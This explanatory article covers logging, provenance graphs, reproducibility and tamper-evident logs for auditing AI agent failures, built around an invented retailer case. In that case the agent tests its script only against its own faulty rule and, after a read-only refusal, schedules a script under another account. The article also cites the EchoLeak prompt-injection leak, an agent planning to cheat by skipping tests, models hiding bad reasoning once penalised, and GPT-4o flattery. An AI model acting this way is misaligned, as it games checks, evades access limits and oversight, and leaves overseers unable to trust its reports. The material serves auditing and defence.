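# Logging, Traceability and State Restoration for Auditing AI Outputs After a Failure

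## What an audit needs to know after an AI output fails

Logging, traceability and state restoration let people examine an AI system's failure and repair the damage. Logging means recording events as they happen. Traceability is the ability to follow a result back to the inputs, software and people behind it. State restoration means returning files, a database or a model to an earlier, sound condition. Software engineers and accident investigators relied on these practices long before AI systems came into wide use. They matter more now because of agents, which are AI models that run in a loop with tools, so that they act on files, programs or services as well as writing text. A wrong answer in a chat window usually does harm only when someone acts on it, but an agent's wrong action can change a database directly, and other people and programs then build on the change.

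### A worked example

In an invented case, a retailer asks an agent on 1 March to merge duplicate customer records. The agent searches the company's internal wiki and finds a rule that two records with the same telephone number belong to one person. The rule is out of date, because the company now also serves offices and families who share a number. The agent writes a script that applies the rule, then writes tests that check the script against the same rule, so the tests pass. The script runs every night. On 10 March a clerk finds that it has wrongly merged the records of 412 of the company's 60,000 customers. Meanwhile, the company has added 8,300 valid orders to the database.

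An AI output can fail without any program crashing or reporting an error. The auditor needs to know what happened, what caused it, what else is affected, and how to get back to a sound state.

### The parts of an agent

The fault could be in any of several parts of the system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) distinguishes the model from the system prompt, the surrounding code and the tools. The model is a trained network that produces text from text and keeps no memory of earlier calls. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every request. The surrounding code, called scaffolding or a harness, combines the system prompt, the user's request and any earlier results into one input, sends it to the model and carries out the reply. Tools are programs and services the agent can use, such as a browser, a command line or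 a database connection, and each request to use one is a tool call. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that the surrounding code saves and supplies again later. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole system as a cycle in which the agent observes its environment, reasons, acts, updates its memory and repeats until it meets a stopping condition.

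Real failures have come from different parts of the system, and they need different repairs. Ezell and colleagues cite a system prompt change that led Grok, xAI's chatbot, to raise a political topic in unrelated conversations in May 2025. They also cite an agent with broad access to a user's machine that made unintended changes and left the computer unusable. A coding agent can fail to fix a bug because its scaffolding does not pass on all the error messages. In the customer case, the model may have reasoned correctly from a bad page. If so, a better model would have written the same script.

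### The records that answer each question

To learn what happened, the auditor starts with the transcript, the ordered record of one agent run's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome in a January 2026 guide to testing agents. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the customer case, the transcript is not enough, because it ends on 1 March and the merges happen over the following nine nights. The script is an artifact, which is anything an AI system produces that outlasts the moment, whether code, a document, a database change, a decision or a message. Its later effects appear only in a log, a time-ordered record of events written as they happen. Without that log, the auditor cannot tell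 whether the script, a faulty import or a member of staff merged the 412 damaged records. The log also needs enough detail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but not the query or the returned data, so nobody can reconstruct the action.

The cause lies earlier, in the information the agent saw. The auditor needs the text of the wiki page as it stood on 1 March, the system prompt, the model version and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. If an employee corrects the page on 5 March and the transcript holds only its address, the auditor will open the corrected page and may well conclude that the model invented the rule. Ezell and colleagues also match records to suspected causes. User prompts and outside information help to test whether the task or the environment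 was at fault, while scaffolding logs and change histories help to test the system's design. The model's reasoning and actions help to test for both kinds of fault, and for errors of understanding or judgement.

Their own case study shows what outsiders cannot determine without such records. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let attackers obtain confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories that Copilot's safeguards had not stopped the leak, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request or had recognised that they were not from the user and complied anyway. The model's chain of thought might help settle this, but it would not be enough by itself, because written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. *LEDGER* (2026),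 a proposal for linking the claims in an agent's output to the evidence for them, therefore directs reviewers to the observed actions, artifacts and checks as well as the agent's explanation.

A similar dispute arose at Amazon. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported that four high-severity incidents had hit the company's retail website in one week and, citing the Financial Times, connected them with its AI initiatives. Amazon replied that the incidents were unrelated and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, the company said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. Readers outside Amazon have no transcript or log to check which account of the cause is correct.

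To find out what else is affected, an auditor needs provenance, the recorded links from an artifact back to the inputs, model version and people it came from. The auditor can also follow those links forwards, from the wiki page to every other script or document that relied on the same rule, and from the merged records to the invoices, parcels and mailing lists that used them. Without the links, the company knows only about the 412 errors the clerk happened to find in one table, and has to search everything else by hand.

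To restore the system, the company's engineers need a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the system's state at one moment. Suppose they have one from the evening of 1 March, before the first run. Rollback, the return to an earlier checkpoint, would correct the records of the 412 customers but erase 8,300 valid orders. If orders are spread evenly across customers, only about 57 of those orders belong to people whose records are wrong, so rollback would erase thousands of other customers' orders unnecessarily. A more careful repair would separate the 412 customers' merged records and leave all other records unchanged. It requires a copy of each record from before its merge, and a log of later orders detailed enough for someone to assign each disputed order to the right person. Without the earlier copies, the repair may be impossible, because a merge discards the information about which address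 belonged to whom. If a parcel has gone to the wrong household, the company needs a compensating action, such as a refund, to make up for an earlier action that nobody can exactly undo.

All this got worse with time because about 900 new orders arrived each day. A monitor is a program or model that examines an agent's actions or reasoning and blocks them or raises an alarm. A monitor that held the script until a person had reviewed a sample of the proposed merges might have caught the fault on the first night, before there were later orders to disentangle.

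### Debugging logs and evidence

Engineers write most logs for their own use. A debugging log helps a developer reproduce a fault, and the developer may reasonably reduce its detail, change its format or delete old entries to save space. The customer whose parcel went missing, or an insurer or a court, needs information that debugging may not require. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, observe that a record can be technically complete for debugging and still leave an institution unable to answer for the action. For example, a tool history may prove that an agent sent a message but not show whose request authorised the recipient, which policy permitted the message or who can retract it.

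Part of the difference is therefore what the log records. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), on the security of a popular open-source agent, calls for traces that let an investigator determine what the agent saw, which decision path it followed, what authority it used and which outside component influenced the result. Suppose the retailer has a rule that no script may alter customer records without the data manager's approval, but its log has no field for approvals. Nian and colleagues show that an auditor then cannot determine from the log whether the rule was followed, no matter how many more entries of the same kind it contains. Later analysis of the log cannot recover a field that the system never captured.

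Logs and audit records also differ in how people keep them. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), which proposes an architecture for networks of agents, treats logs as raw software output and an audit record as governed evidence, with requirements for retention, access, integrity and accountability. Integrity matters most to an outsider, who has little reason to trust a file that its owner could have rewritten. A tamper-evident log makes later changes to any entry detectable, for example by linking the entries in a chain of cryptographic hashes.

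Keeping a full transcript for everyone to read would also cause problems, because it may contain private messages, passwords or the work of employees who had no part in the failure. Shi and DiFranzo propose separate views of a common record, all tied to the same action identifier. A developer would see the detailed run, and an auditor would see provenance, permissions and the policy versions in force. The misdirected customer might need only the action that concerned them, the authority claimed for it, the responsible organisation's name and a way to get it corrected.

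### From flight recorders to audit trails

The model for these audits is the aircraft flight recorder. According to *Black box flight recorder*, a history by Australia's defence science agency, DST Group, David Warren conceived the device in 1953 after several unexplained crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner. His team had a demonstration model in 1957. After another unexplained crash, at Mackay in 1960, a judge ordered recorders for all future Australian aircraft. Large airliners now carry two, according to *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* by the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. One records sounds and voices in the cockpit, and the other records at least 88 measurements, such as altitude and airspeed. Both usually sit in the tail, where they are most likely to survive. The NTSB uses the recordings as one of many tools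 in its investigations.

Aviation also shows how evidence is lost when recordings are kept too briefly. In a near miss in July 2017, an Air Canada airliner approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and passed over two aircraft before climbing away. The cockpit recorder kept only two hours of sound and had overwritten the crew's conversation before the airline's officials learned how serious the event was. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), the US rule that raises the minimum to 25 hours, cites 14 events with overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018 and at least 14 more investigations since then that were hampered by the same problem. The extra cost is at most about $5,209 per recorder. The retailer faces the same hazard over a longer period. If it kept logs for only seven days, the records of the agent's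 run and the first merges would have been deleted before the clerk noticed anything.

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka applied the idea to robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), arguing that without such a recorder it would be hard to discover how and why a robot had caused an accident. A draft standard by Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), calls for time-stamped records of sensor readings, motor commands and the robot's decisions, ideally with reasons. Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. For AI in general, Brundage and colleagues defined an audit trail in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) as "a traceable log of steps in system operation", possibly extending to design and testing. They urged standards bodies to work out requirements for safety-critical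 uses, because none yet existed for AI.

A flight recorder helps investigators explain an accident, but it isn't used to rebuild the aircraft. The retailer wants an explanation and also wants its database restored, including the records its script went on changing every night after the agent had finished.

Researchers, companies and government institutes from 13 countries included auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, in a consensus reached through a meeting in Singapore in 2026. Their definition requires an agent's decisions and actions to remain "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties", both while the agent is running and after it has finished. Reconstruction covers what happened and much of why, while verification requires a record that outsiders can check. A company could meet this definition in full and know exactly how the script damaged each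 of the 412 records, but still have no copy from which to restore them. Nian and colleagues distinguish auditability, which is a property of the system, from auditing, which is the work of reconstruction, and accountability, which is the goal of being able to determine whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible.

### Kinds of evidence

Conceptual work, such as the argument about the missing approval field, can show that a question is unanswerable without a given record, but not how often real systems lack that record. In controlled experiments, researchers plant a fault whose cause they know, then measure how often people or programs find it, or how completely a method restores the earlier state. The results depend on the faults and systems they chose, which are usually smaller and simpler than those in a working company.

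Case reports describe real damage, but the organisation that suffered or caused it often writes the report and decides what to publish. Investigators with access to internal logs can check these reports. Public incident databases cover many more events, but in less depth. Ezell and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor draw on news articles and lack activity logs, system details and information about tools, so they are better suited to counting kinds of harm than to finding causes.

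Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers and other public sources on agents. They found a clear account of traces or monitoring in 37, but a clear account of how to undo or repair an action's outside effects in only 2. One person did most of the coding of the sources, and the sample favoured sources with plenty of technical detail, but the gap is still wide. The review covers only what developers and researchers have described publicly, so some of the systems may have means of recovery that nobody has written about.

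## What a record must contain to reconstruct a failure

A useful record lets an auditor work out which of several possible explanations is correct. The retailer's 412 damaged customer records could have come from an outdated wiki page, a model that misread a correct page, or surrounding code that cut the page short. Any of these would produce the same script and merges, so the auditor can tell them apart only if someone decided to keep the relevant evidence before the fault appeared.

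### Causes and the evidence for them

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent failures into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. They borrow from accident investigation, where a "human factors" analysis traces causes from an organisation's habits down to one person's mistake.

System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding. A fault in one of these can cause a class of failures. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively. OpenAI suggested that training changes that had each looked beneficial might together have caused the problem. Investigators could not confirm or rule out that explanation from a transcript of a flattering conversation. They would need training documentation and a change log for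 each version, covering the scaffolding as well as the model, and sometimes access to the same version to run tests.

Contextual factors are specific to the job: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it found. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that usually looks up a customer's orders but gives generic advice whenever the order system limits its requests. Without the tool's error message, an auditor would probably blame the model. The record must therefore include each tool's version, access requirements and errors, and its state before, during and after use.

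Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. An agent that adds card payments to a website might overlook an existing function, fail to realise that a subscription needs repeated billing, build its own card form when a safer ready-made one exists, or leave out error handling. The term describes behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind. To check for these errors, the auditor compares the model's inputs with its reasoning text and its actions.

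In the customer case, the two most useful stored texts are the wiki page as it stood on 1 March and the exact input that the scaffolding sent to the model. If neither mentions that offices and families may share a telephone number, the page was at fault. If the page mentions this exception but the input doesn't, the scaffolding cut it. If the input includes the exception but the script ignores it, the model made the error.

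This comparison works only if the company logs each component separately. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing the inputs and outputs of every model and every piece of scaffolding, including filters and the code that interprets replies. The incident report can include a redacted version, while the developer keeps the full logs for investigators who request them.

### The whole trajectory

The transcript of a single run may not go back far enough to reconstruct a failure. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to list what investigators need after an attacker compromises an agent, and suggests that the same list could be used for accidents. Because an agent's failure develops over many steps, the paper calls for a record of the whole trajectory: the messages, reasoning, tool calls and memory accesses that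 led to the harm. It also calls for a record of the model's input at each step, since harmful text may appear there briefly and then disappear.

Memory needs particular care because an agent can save an error and act on it later. Suppose the retailer's agent saves a note on 1 March that accounts with the same telephone number belong to a single customer. An employee corrects the wiki page on 5 March. On 8 March the agent reads its old note during another task and merges two supplier accounts. An auditor with only that day's transcript would see the note but could not tell who wrote it or when. Pustozerova and colleagues ask the company to record a version number for each memory or data source, or to keep a full copy if the source has no version number or the agent can write to it. They also ask for the origin of all retrieved data.

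An auditor needs to know both how much autonomy an agent was designed to have and how much it had during the failed run, because the two can differ. The design may allow the agent to act alone in some situations and require approval in others. For example, a retailer's policy might require a person to approve every scheduled script, but an employee may have switched the approval step off. The auditor also needs to know which tools the agent could use and which it did use, since an agent may have access to twenty and use three.

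A record should also show which account made each tool call, because an agent may act with a user's own permissions or under a separate machine account. The person who gave the agent the task may have received it from someone else. Pustozerova and colleagues ask for the full chain of delegation, back to the person or agent that began it.

The record should also include refused attempts. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to retain the actions an agent tried to take as well as those it completed. Suppose the database rejected the agent's first attempt to merge records because its account had read-only access. The agent then wrote a nightly script that ran under another account with write access. An auditor who had only a log of successful actions would find a bad merge rule. With the rejected call, the auditor would also see that the agent had got around a limit on its access, a problem that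 correcting the wiki page would not fix.

All these requirements together give the following record for the customer case.

| Field | What the retailer stores | What the auditor cannot determine without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's exact words, name and time | Whether the agent did the task it received |
| Authority | The person or policy that permitted the merge, and the limits of that permission | Whether anyone had approved the action, and who must answer for it |
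| Delegation and identity | Everyone who passed the task on, and the account behind each tool call | Whose permissions made the change possible |
| Autonomy | The approvals that the design required and those that people gave | Whether a person reviewed the script or could have stopped it |
| Model and settings | Exact version, provider, sampling settings and serving configuration | Whether a model update caused the fault |
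| System prompt and scaffolding | Full text, code version and change log | Whether the developer's own instructions or code caused the fault |
| Model input | The complete text of every call, as the scaffolding assembled it | What the model had in front of it |
| Retrieved data | Content, source, version and time of retrieval | Whether the rule came from the page or from the model |
| Memory | Every item read or written, with its version and writer | Whether an earlier run introduced the error, and which later runs picked it up |
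| Model output | Reasoning text and replies | Whether the stated reasons match the actions |
| Tool calls | Tools available, tools used, arguments, results and errors | Whether the agent gave a bad command or the tool malfunctioned |
| Refused attempts | The rejected call, the rule or person that rejected it, and the agent's next step | Whether a safeguard worked, and whether the agent got round it |
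| Messages between agents | Full text, sender and receiver | Which agent introduced the error |
| State before and after | Copies of the affected records, or pointers to them | What changed, and what to restore |
| Links to artifacts | An identifier for each file, record or message that the run produced | What else depends on the faulty result |
| Order and gaps | Timestamps, sequence numbers and a count of lost entries | Whether a missing entry means that nothing happened |

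Pustozerova and colleagues also include the authentication tokens an agent used in their list of what to record. A log containing working tokens would be worth stealing, and a token's identifier is enough to show which account acted. They also note that a browser agent's low-level log entries may record a click at some position on the screen, when investigators need to know that the agent pressed "approve".

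A record must also show when recording failed. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for agents that lets the agent continue if recording fails, and writes a separate file noting that it lost events. An auditor who finds no approval in the log can then check whether the recorder was working at the time.

Neither Ezell and colleagues nor Pustozerova and colleagues test whether investigators who have such a record reach the right answer. Their lists are based on known cases and expert judgement, and Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which fields should be compulsory.

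### Provenance as a graph

Even with a complete transcript, an auditor still has to work out which entry led to which result. A provenance record stores those links. The usual standard for provenance is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which has three kinds of node. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a customer record. An activity is something that happens, such as a program run. An agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, which can be a person or ordinary software as well as an AI agent.

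Named relations connect the nodes. An activity *used* an entity, and a new entity *wasGeneratedBy* an activity. An activity *wasAssociatedWith* an agent, an entity *wasAttributedTo* an agent, and one activity *wasInformedBy* another.

This is a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of nodes and E is the set of links. Each link points from a result to something it depended on. *Minos* (2026), a system for tracing cyberattacks, also requires the graph to be acyclic, which means that no path leads back to its starting point. The script both reads and changes the customer record, so using a single node for that record would create a cycle. Each version therefore needs its own node, and the records before and after the merge are different entities.

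*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends general PROV, which has no specific category for prompts or model responses, to include both. It defines an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, and each tool execution as an activity informed by one or more model calls. Each model call uses a prompt and a specific model, with its name, provider and settings, and generates a response. The AI steps are then recorded in the same graph as ordinary programs and data.

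The design was applied to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent chooses control settings for each layer based partly on its earlier decisions. One bad choice can therefore affect every layer above it. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

*LLMography* (2026) reports that general provenance models still omit corrections, rejected alternatives and human validation from people's work with AI. If an employee at the retailer rejected the agent's first script and accepted its second, the record needs a node for each script and one for the employee's decision.

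### Searching backward and forward

A backward search starts from a bad result and follows every link towards its sources. Suppose the clerk reports customer record 20417, which now combines two people. The search runs as follows:

1. The script's run on the night of 3 March generated the merged version of record 20417.
2. That run used the script file and the two earlier customer records.
3. A tool call on 1 March generated the script file.
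4. A model call informed that tool call.
5. The model call used a prompt that contained the user's request, the system prompt and version 12 of the wiki page.
6. Version 12 of the page has an attribution to the employee who wrote the rule.

The search returns everything upstream, most of which did not cause the failure. A correctly merged record from the same night was produced with the same script, prompt and wiki page. The auditor has to compare good and bad results to find what differs. Here the difference is in the earlier customer records, because the bad merges joined different people who shared a telephone number.

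Database researchers divide provenance more finely, as *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) explains. Where-provenance is the place a value came from, such as the earlier record that supplied the address. Why-provenance is the set of source records needed to justify a result, here the two records with the same number. How-provenance describes the transformation, here the merge rule. An engineer separating the two customers again needs the where-provenance of every field, while the person correcting the rule needs the how-provenance.

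A forward search follows the same links in the opposite direction. Starting from version 12 of the wiki page, it finds the script and the agent's tests, which both relied on that page, then the nine nightly runs, every record those runs merged, and everything that used those records. It might also find a report by another agent that counted customers under the same rule.

The forward search sometimes returns too much. If the script merged the records of 2,000 customers, the search returns all 2,000, and someone must still pick out the 412 bad ones. It may also return documents whose authors opened the page and ignored it.

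*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates influence from support, because a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. The paper keeps one set of links for what affected a step and another for what justified a claim. If text could have passed from a source to a claim but nobody has recorded that the source supports it, the paper marks the link only as a candidate. It also calls for each link to record its own origin, so that an auditor can see how the record came about.

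In other places the search finds too little. If a clerk copied an address from a merged record into a private spreadsheet, no program recorded the link, and the search stops there without warning. The company can use the results as a list of places to check first, but not as proof that everything else is sound. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found no benchmark that evaluates the complete provenance chain, so it is still unknown how much a forward search typically misses.

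### Why running the agent again is not enough

Without a good record, giving the agent the same task again is a new experiment, because since 1 March the employee has corrected the wiki page and the database has gained new orders. The model may also have changed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud providers may silently put a new version behind the same name.

Even an unchanged model can return different text for the same prompt. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and normally choose each one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, but on most servers the output can still vary between runs.

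Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab explained in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) why identical requests to a language model can produce different outputs. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change a total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding discards the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The software uses different orders of addition for different batch sizes, so two identical requests can produce slightly different numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one is chosen.

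Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to an open model, Qwen3-235B, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the researchers replaced the calculation routines with versions whose results did not depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The repeatable versions were slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions.

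Later results show that the same problem can change verdicts in audit work. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) asked seven commercial models whether documents about blood glucose meters met set requirements. He tested each model through two services and sent each of the 14 combinations 70 prompts, five times a day on two days. Every combination gave varying answers to at least one prompt, and 12 of the 14 changed a verdict, for example from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied". Batching cannot explain all the variation, because most of the services did not allow or did not honour temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 did run at temperature 0, and it still changed its verdict on 4 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's service, but on none through Amazon's.

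Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts all day, then changed one or two the next day under the same model name. A company that tested it for only one day would have called its verdicts stable. The evidence cited for verdicts was even less stable than the verdicts themselves. Claude Opus 5.5, accessed through Anthropic's service, changed its verdict on 11 prompts but cited different passages on 23.

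Suzuki also ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on his own hardware with batch-independent routines, and all 700 outputs were identical. With those routines switched off and eight programs sending requests at once, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts. The routines made the job 18% slower. Suzuki works for the company that built the repeatable system, but his comparison changed only one setting on one server, so the cause is fairly clear.

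Other teams are trying to reduce the overhead of making outputs repeatable. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a constant shape, and *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch layout around the requests that need protection. *Vosti* (2026) adds that repeatable arithmetic is not enough, since the server's scheduler and its cache of earlier calculations can also change what the model processes. All these methods require control of the server, so customers of a hosted model must instead store the outputs when they are generated.

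### Playback, re-execution and resampling

An auditor can use stored outputs in several ways to answer different questions. One way is playback, which means stepping through the recorded outputs without running the model again. Playback shows what the agent did on 1 March, even if the provider has since retired the model.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes a variation in which the surrounding program runs again but receives the stored replies from the model and tools. This tests the program, because any difference in behaviour must come from it or its environment. The recorder stops by default if the program makes a request that has no stored reply. It also blocks actions such as database writes from being repeated unless the operator permits them. Without that protection, an auditor who replayed the retailer's run could merge the customers again.

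Exact re-execution means running the model again under identical conditions and checking that the output is identical. It helps when someone disputes the record, because a match is good evidence that this model, given this input, wrote this script. It requires the same model version, serving software and settings, and often the same type of processor. Suzuki found that outputs changed with the processor model and the server's scheduling settings, so the record should include both.

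Resampling means running the model many times from a chosen point in the transcript. It shows how likely an outcome was and how that likelihood changes when the auditor alters one input. If the model writes the faulty rule in 95 of 100 runs with the old wiki page and in 2 of 100 with the corrected page, the old page explains most of the fault. A single rerun can easily mislead, and even ten may be too few. If the model makes an error in one run out of twenty, ten reruns will all look sound about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

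### Reasoning text as testimony

The chain of thought often gives the quickest lead. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent's reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping tests. They also cite Baker and colleagues' (2025) finding that penalising such reasoning during training can lead a model to hide the bad behaviour. The absence of suspicious reasoning is therefore weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

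An auditor can check each factual claim in the agent's reasoning against its recorded actions. Suppose the agent wrote, "I checked 50 sample merges and they look right." The tool calls should include a query that returned 50 records. If they do not, and the recorder was working, the claim is false. If they do, the auditor can check whether any of the 50 records involved a shared office telephone.

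Claims about motive are harder to check. The agent may write that it chose the rule because of the wiki page, when its training would have led it to write the same rule anyway. The tool calls can confirm that it opened the page before writing the script. To find out whether the page made a difference, the auditor has to remove it and resample.

### The cost of keeping everything

Text is cheap to store. A company that makes 10,000 agent runs a day and keeps 8 MB for each would accumulate 80 GB a day, or about 14.6 TB over six months. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing all six months of records would cost about $292 a month.

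Much of this is repetition, because each model call sends most of the earlier conversation again. An 8 MB run might consist of 40 calls with an average input of 200 KB. If the input grows steadily to 400 KB, storing each piece of text once would take about 0.4 MB per run and reduce the six-month total to roughly 0.73 TB. The company must also keep an ordered list of the pieces in each call so that the auditor can tell whether the scaffolding dropped part of the wiki page.

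Saving images can greatly increase the storage that records need. A browser agent that saves 100 screenshots of 1 MB each produces 100 MB per run. At 10,000 runs a day, that is 1 TB daily and about 182 TB in six months. Snapshots of whole databases, which engineers may need for restoration, can be even larger.

### The surveillance objection

A stronger objection is that a record of everything an agent does also captures information about the people around it, including employees' questions, mistakes and working hours, and customers' addresses and complaints. A manager could use the record to rate staff, and a thief would find all of this information in one place. European data protection law also requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose.

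Redacting sensitive details partly addresses this, but careless redaction can destroy evidence. If the retailer blanked out every telephone number, the auditor could no longer see that the bad merges joined people who shared a number. Replacing each number with a secret code would work better, provided the same number always produced the same code, because the auditor could then see the match without seeing the number.

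Automatic redaction also misses a lot. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that NovaFabric's scanner matches known patterns and can miss passwords, some kinds of access key, and personal data in general. Its "minimal" recording level still stores full prompts and replies, so a company that relied on the setting's name would keep far more data than it expected.

Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company keeps from the information it discloses, and suggest disclosing different levels of detail to the public, to researchers reproducing an incident and to a court. For public reports, they prefer broad categories to free text because free text can identify people. They also warn that an attacker could provoke an incident at a company to force confidential details into the resulting report.

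Restricting what the records may be used for addresses the risk that a manager will use them to rate staff. European aviation law is a working precedent. Pustozerova and colleagues note that it makes reporting compulsory, removes identities and protects people who report from punishment. The retailer could similarly ban the use of agent transcripts in staff appraisals, require an auditor to name an incident before opening a full transcript, and have the system log each opening. Employees would still have to trust the company to follow its own rules, unless someone outside management, such as a staff representative, also had to approve access.

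## How a log can be trusted and what it cannot prove

A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect later edits. It relies on a cryptographic hash, which is a short value calculated from data of any length. SHA-256, the usual method, produces a 256-bit (32-byte) hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

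### The hash chain

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the entry's text and the previous hash. If eᵢ is the text of entry i, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, then:

Hᵢ = SHA-256(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

H₀ is an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. The table shows four log lines from the customer case. Real hashes have 64 characters, so the table uses invented four-character ones.

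| Entry | Text | Original hash | Hash after a change to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March 14:10, agent saves merge script | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2 | 1 March 14:12, agent schedules script nightly, approval: none | c27e | 09b6 |
| 3 | 3 March 23:00, script merges records 20417 and 31862 | 81d0 | e41c |
| 4 | 10 March 09:30, clerk reports record 20417 | 5be4 | 7a35 |

Suppose a manager later changes entry 2 to read "approval: data manager". An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 09b6 for that entry, but the log has c27e. If the manager also replaces the stored hash, the mismatch moves to entry 3, whose hash depended on c27e. To hide the change, the manager has to replace every hash from entry 2 to the end.

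A computer can recalculate the hashes in a fraction of a second, so a chain alone gives little protection against whoever controls the whole log. That person can also delete the last entry, entry 4, without recalculating anything. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design DNA, points out that a valid chain remains valid if someone removes entries from the end. The auditor therefore needs the latest hash and the number of entries from a source outside the retailer's control.

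### Signatures, changing keys and anchors

A digital signature makes it harder for an intruder to rebuild the chain. The recorder signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who can edit the log files but doesn't have the private key cannot sign the altered entries. However, an intruder who takes over the recording machine may also get the key.

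*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) proposes a way to limit the damage from a stolen key. The recording machine starts with a secret key, A₀, and gives a copy to a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it uses the current key to calculate an authentication code, hashes that key to get the next one, and erases the old one. In simplified form, Aⱼ₊₁ = hash(Aⱼ). An intruder who breaks in after entry 1,000 finds the key for entry 1,001 but cannot calculate the earlier keys from it, so cannot forge earlier entries. The trusted machine can still calculate every key from A₀ and check the whole log.

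These are called forward-secure keys, and they protect only what the machine wrote before the break-in. They also depend on the machine erasing its old keys. A retailer that planned to rewrite its own log could keep a copy of A₀. Kelsey warned in a 2006 mailing-list message that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written" (reproduced in Travis H., 2006, *Interesting bit of a quote*).

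Cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent one. Schneier and Kelsey pointed to hardware that cannot overwrite data, such as a writable CD or a paper printout, as a way to prevent deletion. The modern equivalent is write-once cloud storage, which AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends for agent logs that a company needs for compliance.

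The retailer could alter its own log, so it has to send the latest hash to someone outside the company at regular intervals, which is called anchoring. The recipient could be a business partner, a timestamping service that signs the hash with the current time, or a public blockchain. The hash is only 32 bytes and does not disclose the log's contents. If the retailer anchors its log on 4 March, any later change to entries 1 to 3 will produce a mismatch with the anchored hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log that stays within the operator's own systems may be tamper-evident, but outsiders still have to trust the operator.

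*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested these protections one layer at a time by tampering with an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, because no entry follows it. It also missed every fork, where the log's keeper continues two versions from the same point and shows them to different people. Comparing the log with the anchored hashes exposed all the forks.

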